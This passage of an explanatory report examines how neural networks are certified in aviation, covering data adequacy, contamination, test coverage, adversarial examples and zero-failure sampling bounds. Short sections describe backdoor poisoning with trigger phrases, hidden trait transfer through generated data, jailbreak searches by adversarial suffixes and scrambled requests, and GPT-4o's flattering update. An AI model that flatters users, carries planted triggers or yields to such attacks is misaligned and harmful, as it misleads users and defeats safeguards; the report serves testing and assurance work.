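Practice had already departed from these figures by the 1990s. Peter Bartlett pointed out in *Generalization and the Size of the Weights in Neural Networks* (1996) that networks often did well with far fewer training examples than weights, and he proposed bounds based on the size of the weights. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues assigned random labels to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard image set, and ordinary image classifiers still learned every label. A bound that depends only on a network's design must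 also cover networks trained on random labels, so it can't explain why the same designs generalise well when the labels are correct.

Newer bounds take account of the weights that training found. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated one in 2017 for a network that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. Their upper bound on the error was about 16%, while the measured test error was about 3%. This was progress, because earlier bounds for deep networks had often exceeded 100%, but an engineer who needs to show a 1% error could not use it.

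### Testing on data the network has never seen

Held-out data provide a much tighter limit. If engineers freeze a network and test it on 10,000 independent examples drawn from the conditions of use, the measured error rate lies within 1.6 percentage points of the true one, with 99% confidence. This limit does not depend on the number of weights, so it is the same for a network with 61 weights as for one with a trillion.

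The test examples had no influence on the weights, so each one is an independent trial, like a coin toss. Training selected the weights to fit the training examples, so an error bound based on those examples has to allow for every set of weights that training could have selected. The independent test set in the 2002 report therefore still works for a deep network, and it now provides much of the assurance that the N and W rule was supposed to provide.

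The guarantee is easy to lose. If developers adjust the network after testing and retest it on the same data, the test data begin to influence the weights. Ten thousand video frames from fifty landings are also much weaker evidence than ten thousand landings, because consecutive frames look almost alike. The limit applies only to the distribution the test data came from, so engineers still have to show that those data resemble the conditions of use.

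### What aviation asks of the data

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied this problem with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, in the Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) project. Its main example was a camera system that finds the runway. Aviation Today's *Second EASA Joint Report Explains Key Elements* (2021) records that the first study, from 2020, found that using neural networks in safety-critical avionics was technically feasible. The second, from May 2021, worked out the harder parts of a W-shaped development process, which adds stages for managing data and checking the training to the usual V-shaped process for aircraft systems.

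*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) summarized the CoDANN advice that engineers should verify the data, the training and the finished network separately. The data should be traceable to their origins and cover the intended operation. Training should be repeatable and converge. The advice does not include a required number of records per weight.

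Current aviation work describes adequate data by their properties. Four matter most, and a runway detector illustrates them:

- **Completeness:** the data cover all the stated conditions, such as every permitted combination of daylight, visibility and distance from the runway.
- **Representativeness:** the data resemble real operation, including how often each condition occurs.
- **Accuracy:** the labels are right, so the marked corners of the runway are where the real corners appear in the image.
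- **Traceability:** engineers can follow each image back to its flight and camera, and through every later change.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If one approach in a thousand is in low sun on a wet runway, a representative set of 10,000 approaches contains about ten of them, too few to measure the error rate in those conditions reliably. Engineers can collect extra examples and give them less weight when calculating the overall error rate, but to set the weights they need to know how common the conditions are in real operation. According to slides from EASA's research project on approving machine-learning applications, completeness and representativeness "often go unaddressed" and few tools exist for either.

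Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that EASA still asks for quantifiable generalisation bounds in its guidance, along with evidence of stable behaviour across the operational design domain (the stated conditions of use). They also note that no finite test set can certify every possible input. Researchers can seldom make generalisation bounds tight enough for a deep network, at least when they derive them from the training data. A bound from held-out data is easier to obtain, provided that its assumptions hold. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act, and its presentation that month cited a duty to examine data for biases likely to affect people's health and safety.

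For some small domains, engineers don't need to show that the training data is sufficient. Christensen and colleagues worked with two simplified collision-avoidance systems whose correct advisories fill large tables. They trained small networks to reproduce the tables, ran the networks on every entry, and stored each mistake in a lookup table that overrides the network. The best designs got at least 97% of the entries right before correction, and the combined system matches every entry. It is almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

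The guarantee holds only at the grid points. When an aircraft's state falls between them, the result still depends on rounding or interpolation, and any mistake in the original table carries over to the network. The F-15's pre-trained network was also a compressed table of known values, so this approach would suit it better than the N and W rule would. The approach doesn't work for a network that takes camera images, because nobody could list and label every possible image.

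### A data adequacy argument for a runway detector

A data adequacy argument is a reasoned case that the data are sufficient in amount, coverage and quality for the intended use. Gariel and colleagues set out a process for making this argument for a network that detects other aircraft, and suggested that the same reasoning would work for runways. They state the goal of the process as follows: "Acceptable performance on the certification dataset implies performance in the operational domain." Developers keep the certification dataset apart until the final test.

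Suppose a detector must find the runway during daylight approaches to 30 named runways, in visibility of at least five kilometres. The overall claim is that the data are good enough to show that the detector fails on fewer than 1% of approaches. The table breaks that claim into parts.

| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The data cover the stated conditions | Number of approaches for each combination of runway, light, weather and distance | The list may omit a condition that matters, such as fresh paint on a nearby taxiway |
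| The data resemble real operation | Comparison with records of ordinary flights | Test crews may fly mostly in good weather |
| The labels are accurate | Surveyed runway corners, aircraft position, and a second person's check of a sample | An error in camera alignment shifts every label the same way |
| Every image is traceable | Dataset version, flight, camera and processing history | A well-documented image can still be unsuitable |
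| The test is independent | Separate flights, preferably by another organisation | Both sets may share the same runways, season and camera |
| There are enough test data | Number of independent approaches without a failure | Rare conditions contribute only a few approaches |

For the last claim, 300 independent approaches without a failure would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If each approach produced 200 images, someone could treat the 60,000 images as independent and claim a failure rate below 0.005%. That figure would be too low by up to a factor of 200, because one patch of glare can spoil every image in an approach.

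The same data can be inadequate for a different claim. If the operator wants to use the detector at runways that are not in the data, each runway counts as one independent sample. Thirty runways without a failure show only that the detector would fail at fewer than about 10% of similar runways. More flights to the same thirty runways would not lower that figure.

Simulated images can fill gaps in the training data, but whether the data is sufficient then also depends on how realistic those images are. LARD, a public dataset for runway detection from 2023, consists mostly of synthetic images, with a smaller number from real landings. Simulation provides exact labels and unusual approach angles, but the detector may learn features of the simulated images that real ones lack. Engineers on the F-15 could compare their simulation with wind-tunnel measurements of a few coefficients, but checking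 whether a simulated image is realistic enough is much less definite.

The most serious weakness is the list of conditions. On the F-15, engineers knew from aeronautics which variables affected each coefficient. For a network that processes camera images, engineers list what they think makes images differ, but the network receives pixels and may respond to something nobody listed. Gariel and colleagues expect developers to discover such conditions during development and add data for them. Each addition to the final test set makes it less independent, so developers need fresh data for the next test.

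The aim of the 2002 rule still applies to a deep network with one task, but engineers need a structured argument in place of the count. This argument takes more work than multiplying the number of weights by 100 and relies more on judgement. But it also addresses faults that NASA's formula could not detect, such as when six thousand records are perfectly labelled but cover the wrong conditions.

### Unknown sources in web-scale data

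The four data properties are much harder to show for a general-purpose model. Its training text may come from billions of web pages as well as books, code and the output of other models. Many developers, including some that release their models' weights, publish the number of tokens but not the text, so outsiders can't check the data's origin or accuracy.

Disclosure makes training data easier to assess. The developers of Apertus and SmolLM3 published their data sources and preparation methods. In April 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, a tool that searches the trillions of tokens used to train the institute's own models for passages that match an answer word for word. A match shows that the text was in the training data but does not prove that it caused the answer. Since August 2025, the EU has also required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary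 of their training content. A summary can name the largest web sources, but it is far less detailed than the image-by-image history that Gariel and colleagues wanted for a certified detector.

A small amount of bad data can affect a model even when the corpus is huge. In October 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents in the training data that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 documents were enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. All the models had roughly the same number of tokens per parameter, so checking the ratio in NASA's rule would not have revealed the planted documents. The researchers chose this harmless behaviour because it was easy to measure, and they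 did not establish whether more dangerous behaviour would be as easy to plant.

Developers can also change a model by removing data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, and reported in August 2025 that the models knew little about the subject but otherwise performed normally. Further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material did not fully restore the knowledge. Developers can therefore support a claim that a particular subject is absent from the data with evidence, at least if they control the whole corpus. But the models could still use such information when someone supplied it in a prompt.

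### Test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a model's training data include test questions or close copies of them. Researchers publish most benchmarks on the web, and developers collect training data from the web, so the two can overlap unintentionally. Developers can protect a runway detector's test set by collecting it on separate flights, but there is no simple equivalent for general-purpose models.

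Mingqi Wu and colleagues measured the effect in July 2025. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, the first 60% of each question in the MATH-500 benchmark. The model completed the rest word for word in about 55% of cases, and it correctly answered more than half of the questions without seeing the end of them. On a benchmark released after the model, it completed none of the questions word for word. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, completed only about 4% of the MATH-500 questions word for word. These comparisons make memorisation a much more likely explanation than skill at guessing how a mathematics question ends.

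The leaked questions also distorted research on training methods. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in June 2025 that further training with random rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. When Wu and colleagues tested the idea on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Researchers relying on MATH-500 could have concluded that it hardly mattered whether the rewards were correct.

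Software benchmarks show a weaker form of the same pattern. Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, without the code. The best model named the faulty file in 76% of cases, compared with at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. Some of the difference could come from more helpful bug reports or more predictable file names, but a model that can locate a fault without the code was probably trained on material from that project.

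Developers usually look for leaked test questions by searching the training data for long runs of identical words, which misses translations and rewordings. In 2023 Shuo Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test questions, and it matched GPT-4's scores on those tests, while the usual search found none of the reworded questions. Secret questions, or questions written after the training data were collected, give better protection. Neither protects for long, because people publish new questions, and a developer who runs a secret test several times can start to tune the model to it.

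### Later training on feedback

After the first stage of training, developers usually train a language model further on human ratings, on ratings from other models, or on tasks that software can mark. The model writes many of the examples itself during this training, so reviewers can't inspect them in advance, and the examples change as the model changes. Developers therefore have to keep a log of the examples during the run, instead of relying on a dataset with a fixed version number as Gariel and colleagues did.

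The training data also depends on the people or programs that give the ratings. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after a few days because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened another signal that limited flattery. The ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked at that moment, but they were inadequate for training the model to give good answers.

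Machine-generated data can pass inspection and still transfer an unwanted trait to a model trained on it. In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything suspicious from the sequences and trained a second copy of the original model on them. The copy then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. A reviewer would therefore need to know which model wrote the data, because inspecting the numbers did not reveal the trait.

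### No fixed population to represent

Even with perfect records of the training data, a developer would still need to know what the data should represent. For a runway detector, they should represent the set of approaches in the stated conditions. A general-purpose model has no such set, because users bring new tasks and change how they use the model as they learn what it can do. A developer can sample last month's conversations, but next month's may differ, partly because of the model itself. Without a defined population, "representative" has no definite meaning, so neither the N and W rule nor its aim applies to the model as a whole.

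An organisation can answer this question again when it uses the model for one defined job. Suppose an airline wants a language model to sort maintenance reports into 20 categories. It can draw a random sample of its own recent reports, have mechanics label them, keep the sample private and measure the model's error rate. It would need to repeat the test whenever the model changes or mechanics change how they write their reports. The case for adequacy then rests on the airline's test data, and the airline can make it without knowing what was in the trillions of tokens used to train the model. This evidence would cover only the sorting of those reports.

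## What happens to test coverage when the inputs are images or text?

A random sample of an airline's maintenance reports would show how often a model mislabels ordinary reports, but it would contain few unusual ones. NASA wanted engineers to test unusual cases too. Mackall and colleagues advised testing between the training points and looking for unexpected jumps in the output. They also recommended testing the entire boundary of the permitted range, or a sufficient sample of it, rather than just the corners and midpoints. They asked for particular care near the speed of sound, where the controller's gains can change rapidly.

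To follow this advice, engineers have to test inputs so close together that they miss no important behavior in between. They could nearly do this with the F-15's inputs.

### How many tests a grid needs

The F-15 specification lists step sizes for disturbing the network's eight inputs around two flight conditions, Mach 0.64 at 16,000 feet and Mach 1.35 at 34,000 feet. Angle of attack and sideslip vary by up to 2 degrees either way in quarter-degree steps, Mach number by 0.04 in steps of 0.005, and each of the four control surfaces by 4 degrees in half-degree steps. Each of those seven inputs therefore takes 17 values. Altitude varies by up to 500 feet either way in steps of 125 feet, so it takes nine values.

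The specification leaves open whether engineers should vary the inputs singly or together. Varying one input at a time takes 121 runs at each flight condition, counting the undisturbed case once. Testing every combination takes 17⁷ × 9 runs, or about 3.7 billion, which would take almost three years at the aircraft processor's rate of 40 runs a second. But no sub-network has more than five inputs, and five inputs with 17 values each have only about 1.4 million combinations. The same processor could run those in ten hours.

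Even the full grid covers only inputs near one flight condition. It spans 6% of the permitted range of Mach numbers and 2% of the range of altitudes. Across all eight inputs, it fills about one fifty-millionth of the permitted space. Engineers needed the separate test set, with points throughout the permitted ranges, to cover the rest.

| Input | Runs, one value at a time | Runs, every combination |
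|---|---|---|
| F-15 sub-network with five inputs | 81 | 1.4 million |
| All eight F-15 inputs | 121 | 3.7 billion |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 38 million | A 1 followed by about 362,500 zeros |
| Prompt of 1,000 tokens | 100 million | A 1 followed by 5,000 zeros |

The image has 150,528 values, one for each of three colours at each pixel, and each value has 256 possible levels. Even with only two levels per value, dark and bright, the number of possible images would still have more than 45,000 digits. The prompt figures assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

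Nearly all of those images look like static and nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so nobody needs to test them. Engineers need to cover the images a camera could take and the prompts people might write. Both sets are far smaller, but nobody can list their members or define their boundaries. On the F-15, engineers could run tests along the Mach 1.6 limit, but they have no similar limit to test along for runway photographs.

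### What happens between the test points

Any grid leaves gaps, and the F-15 engineers could accept theirs because they expected the network's output to change slowly, which is the assumption behind Schumann's sensitivity maps. With quarter-degree steps, every angle of attack in the tested range is within an eighth of a degree of a tested one. Suppose the network is exactly right at the tested angle and the true value barely changes nearby. To reach the 15% error limit between tests, the network's output would have to change by 15% of its range within an eighth of a degree, a rate of more than its full range per degree. A small network trained on gently varying data is unlikely to change that fast, and a sensitivity map would show it if it did.

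Large image classifiers do change that abruptly. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make a network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues started with a photograph that a network labelled a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they changed each pixel value by about one brightness level, the network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

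Goodfellow and colleagues explained the effect using only a weighted sum. Suppose a neuron adds up all 150,528 values of an image, with weights of 0.01 that are positive for half of the values and negative for the rest. An attacker raises every value with a positive weight by 1/255 of the full range and lowers the rest by the same amount. The sum then changes by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by about 0.015, so the attacker's effect is nearly 400 times larger. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be only about two for a five-input network.

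Random noise is therefore a poor way to test an image classifier for such failures, and changing one pixel at a time is worse. A tester could get correct results on thousands of slightly altered copies of a photograph and still miss a similar copy that fails. Training on adversarial examples can make networks more resistant, but in 2024 the best published classifier for CIFAR-10's small images still failed on about a quarter of them when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Formal proofs cover only small changes to particular photographs.

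How much this matters depends on the threat. Camera noise is unlikely to produce the exact pattern that fools a runway detector, so an engineer concerned only with natural conditions may accept the risk. But the smoothness assumption still fails, so the engineer needs another reason to trust the detector on untested images.

### Small changes of wording

With text, testers usually treat two prompts as neighbours if a person would give both the same answer, but language models often answer such prompts differently. *The Wording Effect* (2026), a study of eight models on three benchmarks, found that the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy across valid rephrasings of the same problems averaged 74.7 percentage points. Rewording turned correct answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse. Because the gap depends only on the extremes and tends to widen as testers try more wordings,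 it reveals little about the effect of a typical rewording.

Older models had this problem too. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023. It also cites earlier work in which rewording prompts changed the ranking of models as well as their scores.

An average score can hide how much a model's answers depend on wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes reporting three figures: strict accuracy (the share of questions answered correctly in every wording), expected accuracy (the average across wordings), and accuracy on any wording (the share answered correctly in at least one). Suppose a tester asks 100 questions in five wordings each, and the model answers 50 correctly in every wording, 40 in three of the five, and 10 in none. Its strict accuracy is 50%, its expected accuracy is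 74%, and its accuracy on any wording is 90%. Each wording might score close to 74% on its own, so a test that used only one could miss that the model reliably answers only half the questions.

Rewording a prompt can shift scores on open-ended tasks too. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to describe an alien creature and scored how far each description departed from familiar life. Mistral Large 4, whose scores shifted more than any other model's in the test, averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. The highest score came from a prompt that asked what the creature looked like and how it lived, which arguably asks for more than the original did.

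Other recent results look steadier. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models choices such as whether to shelter a watercolour or a dog in a raincoat from the rain. Across 262 rephrased prompts, it detected no reliable change in how often the models put the living creature first. It excluded any rephrasing that either of two judges rejected, so the test covered only close paraphrases. It also measured overall rates, which can stay constant while individual answers change in both directions.

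*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.7 as stable when it graded 234 outputs of a system that turns questions into database queries. Its agreement with human graders, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.64 to 0.79 across five prompts, with overlapping margins of error. The sample was too small to establish a difference between the prompts, but one may still exist. A second model, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with the humans about equally well under each prompt, but some of its individual verdicts changed, since its agreement with its own original verdicts was only 0.81 to 0.87.

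*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) treats the language model as a mathematical function and analyses it with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near one point from its slope there. Schumann's sensitivity analysis uses the same idea. The approximation works for small changes, but a rewording that a reader barely notices may greatly change the numbers the model computes with. Because a correct answer is evidence about only the prompt tested, testers have to sample wordings as well as questions.

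### Counting neurons instead of inputs

Since nobody can cover the inputs of a deep network, some researchers have tried to cover its internal states. In 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the percentage of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. They modelled it on code coverage, which measures how much of an ordinary program's code its tests have run.

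Neuron coverage is easy to achieve. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly every neuron. Later versions of the measure divide each neuron's output range into sections and count how many the tests reach. This finer count helps only if failures are concentrated in the sections that tests miss, and they don't seem to be. According to *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), adversarial examples occur throughout the regions that these measures define. For natural images, *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) reports that Li and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified images in it.

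Better coverage measures might not solve the underlying problem, because neurons respond to features that the network learned in training. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that a test set can therefore reach high coverage by resembling the training set, including its biases. For example, if a runway detector never learned about snow in training, it may have no neuron that responds to snow, so its coverage score may not reveal that the tests omit snow.

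The most direct evidence for language models comes from *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven coverage measures on five transformers. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than merely noisy inputs, so coverage mostly reflected whether an input was new. Using coverage to guide the search for adversarial inputs produced slightly more of them, by 4.56% according to the abstract and 3.35% according to the introduction. The measures were better at recognising variety. They tracked how widely the inputs were spread in 26 of 33 configurations, and how evenly the inputs covered the categories in 30.

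NLC, one of the newer measures, is based on how the neurons in a layer vary together. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) argues that it is not a coverage measure. NLC has no upper limit, so testers can never reach 100% and know they have finished. Neuron coverage can show that a set of inputs lacks variety, but a high figure gives almost no assurance that the network is safe.

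### Covering combinations of conditions

Testers can also cover the conditions that produce an image instead of its pixels. Suppose a runway scenario has ten parameters, such as time of day, cloud and runway width, with four settings each. That makes about a million combinations. The simplest form of combinatorial testing only requires each pair of settings from different parameters to appear together in at least one test. There are 720 such pairs, and each test contains 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough.

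Combinatorial testing suits ordinary software. In 2004, Richard Kuhn and colleagues reported that interactions among at most six conditions had triggered all the failures in the records they studied. Testers can't assume a similar limit for a deep network, because one output can depend on thousands of inputs at once.

EASA's guidance calls for test data that cover the whole operational design domain. At the German Aerospace Center, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried to turn this into a definite count. Their example was VerticalCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend:

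1. They divided five variables into bins: 100 for the altitude difference, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds until closest approach, and nine for the previous advisory. This made 55.3 million cells.
2. They assumed that the other aircraft flew level and left out the previous advisory, which reduced the count to 192,000.
3. They removed cells in which a collision was physically out of reach. At 3,200 feet per minute, an aircraft can close only about 530 feet in ten seconds. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft were moving apart, leaving 76,416 cells.
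4. They compared those cells with 1.97 million records from earlier simulations. The records reached 2,001 cells, or 2.62%.

The best argument for the method is that even nearly two million records missed 97% of the relevant cells. The method also lists the missing cells, so engineers know which scenarios to run next.

The reductions need scrutiny, though. Most of the saving came from step 2, so even complete coverage would not include intruders that climb or descend. Removing diverging encounters is also questionable, because a wrong advisory could turn an aircraft back towards the other one. One scenario is enough to count a cell as covered, whatever the network does elsewhere in it. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage shows only that someone has tested a region, not that the network behaves correctly there.

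They describe the study as a proof of concept, and it ended with three variables. A camera system might need 20, which at ten bins each would make 10²⁰ cells before any reduction. Each cell would also contain countless different images. The aim of NASA's grid still applies to a runway detector, and scenario coverage is the grid's most direct replacement. The scheme is harder to apply to a language model because it excludes categories with no natural order, such as topic, language and the user's purpose.

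### Searching for failures

Jacklin and colleagues warned that simulations can find problems but can't guarantee their absence, and described two NASA tools that could do more than test a grid of inputs. ANCT could try every combination of chosen inputs, pick combinations at random, or use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the most promising cases. RASCLE tried to find unstable regions in as few runs as possible by calculating the direction in which the aircraft's stability fell fastest and choosing further runs in that direction.

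An attack on an image classifier follows the same procedure as RASCLE, with pixels in place of flight conditions. The attacker calculates which change to each pixel would increase the error fastest, alters the image slightly in that direction, and repeats. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues adapted this to text. They searched for strings of tokens that made a model comply with a harmful request, and the strings they found using open models often worked on commercial ones.

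Simpler searches also work. In December 2024, John Hughes and colleagues repeated harmful requests with random capital letters and scrambled words. When they tried up to 10,000 variants of each request, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 89% of the requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 78%. Both models are now old, but the experiment shows that a tester who tries each request only once can miss many harmful answers.

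Of the methods NASA used, searching for failures carries over best to both deep networks and general-purpose models, but testers need a reliable way to recognise a failure. An F-15 simulation showed plainly when the aircraft became unstable, whereas a person or another model has to judge a written answer. In the text-to-SQL audit, researchers compared GPT-4o mini's verdicts with those of human graders and found 148 false flags. A search also gives no failure rate, because it deliberately concentrates on bad cases, and finding no failures may only mean that the method or the budget was inadequate.

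### Three divided by the number of tests

To estimate a failure rate, testers have to draw cases at random from the conditions of use. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run. The chance that it passes n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the calculation behind the runway detector's 300 approaches.

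Aviation's usual limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need three billion hours without a failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years, or a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years. This difficulty also applies to ordinary software, as Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center had argued by 1993.

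Ten thousand simulators running at 100 times normal speed would complete the required test hours in about four months. But the result would be a failure rate in the simulator, and engineers would need evidence that the simulator is accurate enough to reveal failures that occur once in a billion hours.

The rule also depends heavily on how testers choose the runs, which must be independent and representative, as for any held-out test. The system must also stay the same and behave in the test as it would in service. The bound applies to the average failure rate over all conditions, so a system can meet it and still fail every time in one rare situation. If that situation arises once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of missing it. The average also doesn't predict how often the system will fail when an attacker deliberately creates that situation.

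### A certificate without access to the model

Levy and Perl propose building regulation on this kind of evidence. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then has to show, by sampling, that the failure rate stays below the limit. An outside body can repeat the test without the model's weights. Having the authority set the standard is useful whichever statistical tool regulators choose, because developers can't adjust it after seeing the results.

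The tool they recommend extends their sampling method from single inputs to whole categories. For a car's emergency braking system, the tester would select images of pedestrians, add simulated glare, lens scratches or sensor noise, and estimate how often the network misses the pedestrian. The tester would then average these estimates and add a margin using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true average.

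Levy and Perl set the limit for the braking system at one failure in a billion hours. They say developers can calculate the required sample size in advance, but they do not give the number. At 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires n = ln(100) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples. Testing a billion images every second would take 73 years. The simpler zero-failure rule needs 4.6 billion samples for the same confidence, because Hoeffding's inequality does not account for failures being rare.

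The method needs fewer samples per image because it estimates the failure probability from the tail of its fitted normal distribution. A one-in-a-billion failure lies six standard deviations from the average, while a sample of 1,000 scores rarely contains anything beyond four. The estimate therefore depends on the scores still following the normal distribution in a range where there are no data. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow region of failures, which would make an unsafe system look safe.

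For language models, the scores often fail the test for a normal distribution when the tester introduces random typing errors. In one exhaustive check, the estimated success rates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, which were around 94%. That error is small for a success rate of 94% but far too large to confirm a failure rate of one in a billion. Levy and Perl suggest using changes that do produce normally distributed scores, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning. The certificate would then cover those substitutions but not the typing errors that users actually make.

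The braking example has other gaps. Its limit is per hour but its estimated probability is per image, and a camera taking 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. It starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out ordinary mistakes. It also reports no measured failure rate, and the certificate would no longer apply if conditions moved outside the tested range.

A less strict limit on errors is feasible to test. If an airline could accept one serious error in 10,000 maintenance reports, it would need about 30,000 randomly chosen reports without such an error, and mechanics could label that many. The same test can't be applied to a general-purpose model as a whole, because there is no fixed population of prompts to sample.

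## What replaces the flight envelope when the task is open-ended?

Before an airline can count a language model's errors on maintenance reports, it has to decide which reports the model should handle and what the correct category is for each one. The F-15 engineers had the equivalent information before they trained their network. The flight envelope defined the conditions the network had to handle, and an aerodynamic database contained the correct output for each condition.

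### Limits the software could enforce

The pre-trained network's domain was a list of numerical limits. They covered altitude, Mach number, sideslip of up to 10 degrees, rudder deflection of up to 30 degrees and aileron deflection of up to 40 degrees in either direction. The software reset out-of-range inputs to the nearest limit, so if the aircraft had flown at Mach 1.8, the network would have received the upper limit of 1.6.

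Resetting an input keeps the network within the range of its training data, but the input then no longer matches the aircraft's actual state. If the aircraft is flying at Mach 1.8 and the input is reset to Mach 1.6, the network will return good coefficients for Mach 1.6, which might be poor ones for Mach 1.8. The sample specification by Mackall and colleagues lists the resets but doesn't call for a warning when one occurs. The engineers also had a margin, because they trained and tested the network over a larger envelope than the one in which it flew.

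The limits themselves could be wrong. The canards could move up to 15 degrees in the positive direction, but the training data stopped at 5 degrees because the aircraft's control schedule never commanded more. If someone had later changed the schedule to allow larger angles, the software would have kept resetting them to 5 degrees. Schumann gave a simpler example in his appendix. A seemingly harmless limit that rules out negative altitudes would be wrong for an aircraft flying in Death Valley, which lies below sea level.

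### A correct answer for every point

Besides the reference outputs in the database, engineers needed to know how much error the aircraft could tolerate. Mackall and colleagues recommended varying the controller's gains and using the results to set the network's maximum error. The specification added tests with sensor errors at the limit of the sensors' own tolerance. These tests covered 13 sensors without duplicates, along with the duplicated angle-of-attack probes and air-pressure sensors.

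In every case, the aircraft had to keep acceptable flying qualities and adequate stability margins. The gain margin is how much more strongly the controller could respond before the aircraft became unstable, and the phase margin is how much more lag there could be before the same thing happened. Engineers could trace an error in the network's output to a coefficient, then to the controller's gains, and finally to something a pilot would notice, so the 15% limit on the network's error had a physical meaning.

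### The operating conditions of a runway detector

The nearest modern equivalent of the flight envelope is the operational design domain, a term aviation borrowed from automated driving. EASA's definition includes restrictions on environment, place and time of day. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) presents the second version of the 2023 runway dataset and defines such a domain for a network that finds runways in camera images.

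| Parameter | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Distance to the start of the runway's landing area | 280 to 6,000 metres |
| Sideways angle from the runway's centreline | Up to 3° on either side |
| Angle of the descent path | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up |
| Yaw, relative to the runway | Up to 24° either way, or 18.5° within 2,500 metres |
| Roll | Up to 30° either way, falling to 15° at 4,500 metres and 10° at 2,500 metres |
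| Airports | 260 of the busiest in the world |
| Runway markings | The striped "piano" pattern at the runway's end must be present |
| Weather | "Optimal" |

The first six rows work like the F-15's limits. Software that has the aircraft's position and attitude can check them with a few comparisons. The yaw and roll limits tighten as the aircraft approaches, which describes a real landing better than a fixed range would.

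The last two rows of the table are much looser. Many different skies count as optimal weather, and a striped pattern can be freshly painted or half covered in tyre rubber. The table's geometry can be described by six numbers, but a 1,024 by 1,024 colour image contains about 3.1 million values, so a huge number of different images can satisfy the same conditions.

Bougacha and colleagues produced this variety deliberately. They described each scenario in a small file containing the aircraft's position and attitude, the runway, the date and the time, then rendered the same scenarios from five sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator. The same runway had different textures and levels of realism across the sources. The positions of runway corners also differed by up to several metres, so the team had to correct the coordinates separately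 for each source. An aircraft near the edge of the permitted region could be inside it according to one source and outside it according to another, so the team added a tolerance band around the limits.

Cleaning the data narrowed the domain in a way the table does not show. The team discarded images in which faults in the satellite imagery had badly degraded the runway markings. A real runway with worn paint could meet every condition in the table and still resemble the images they discarded.

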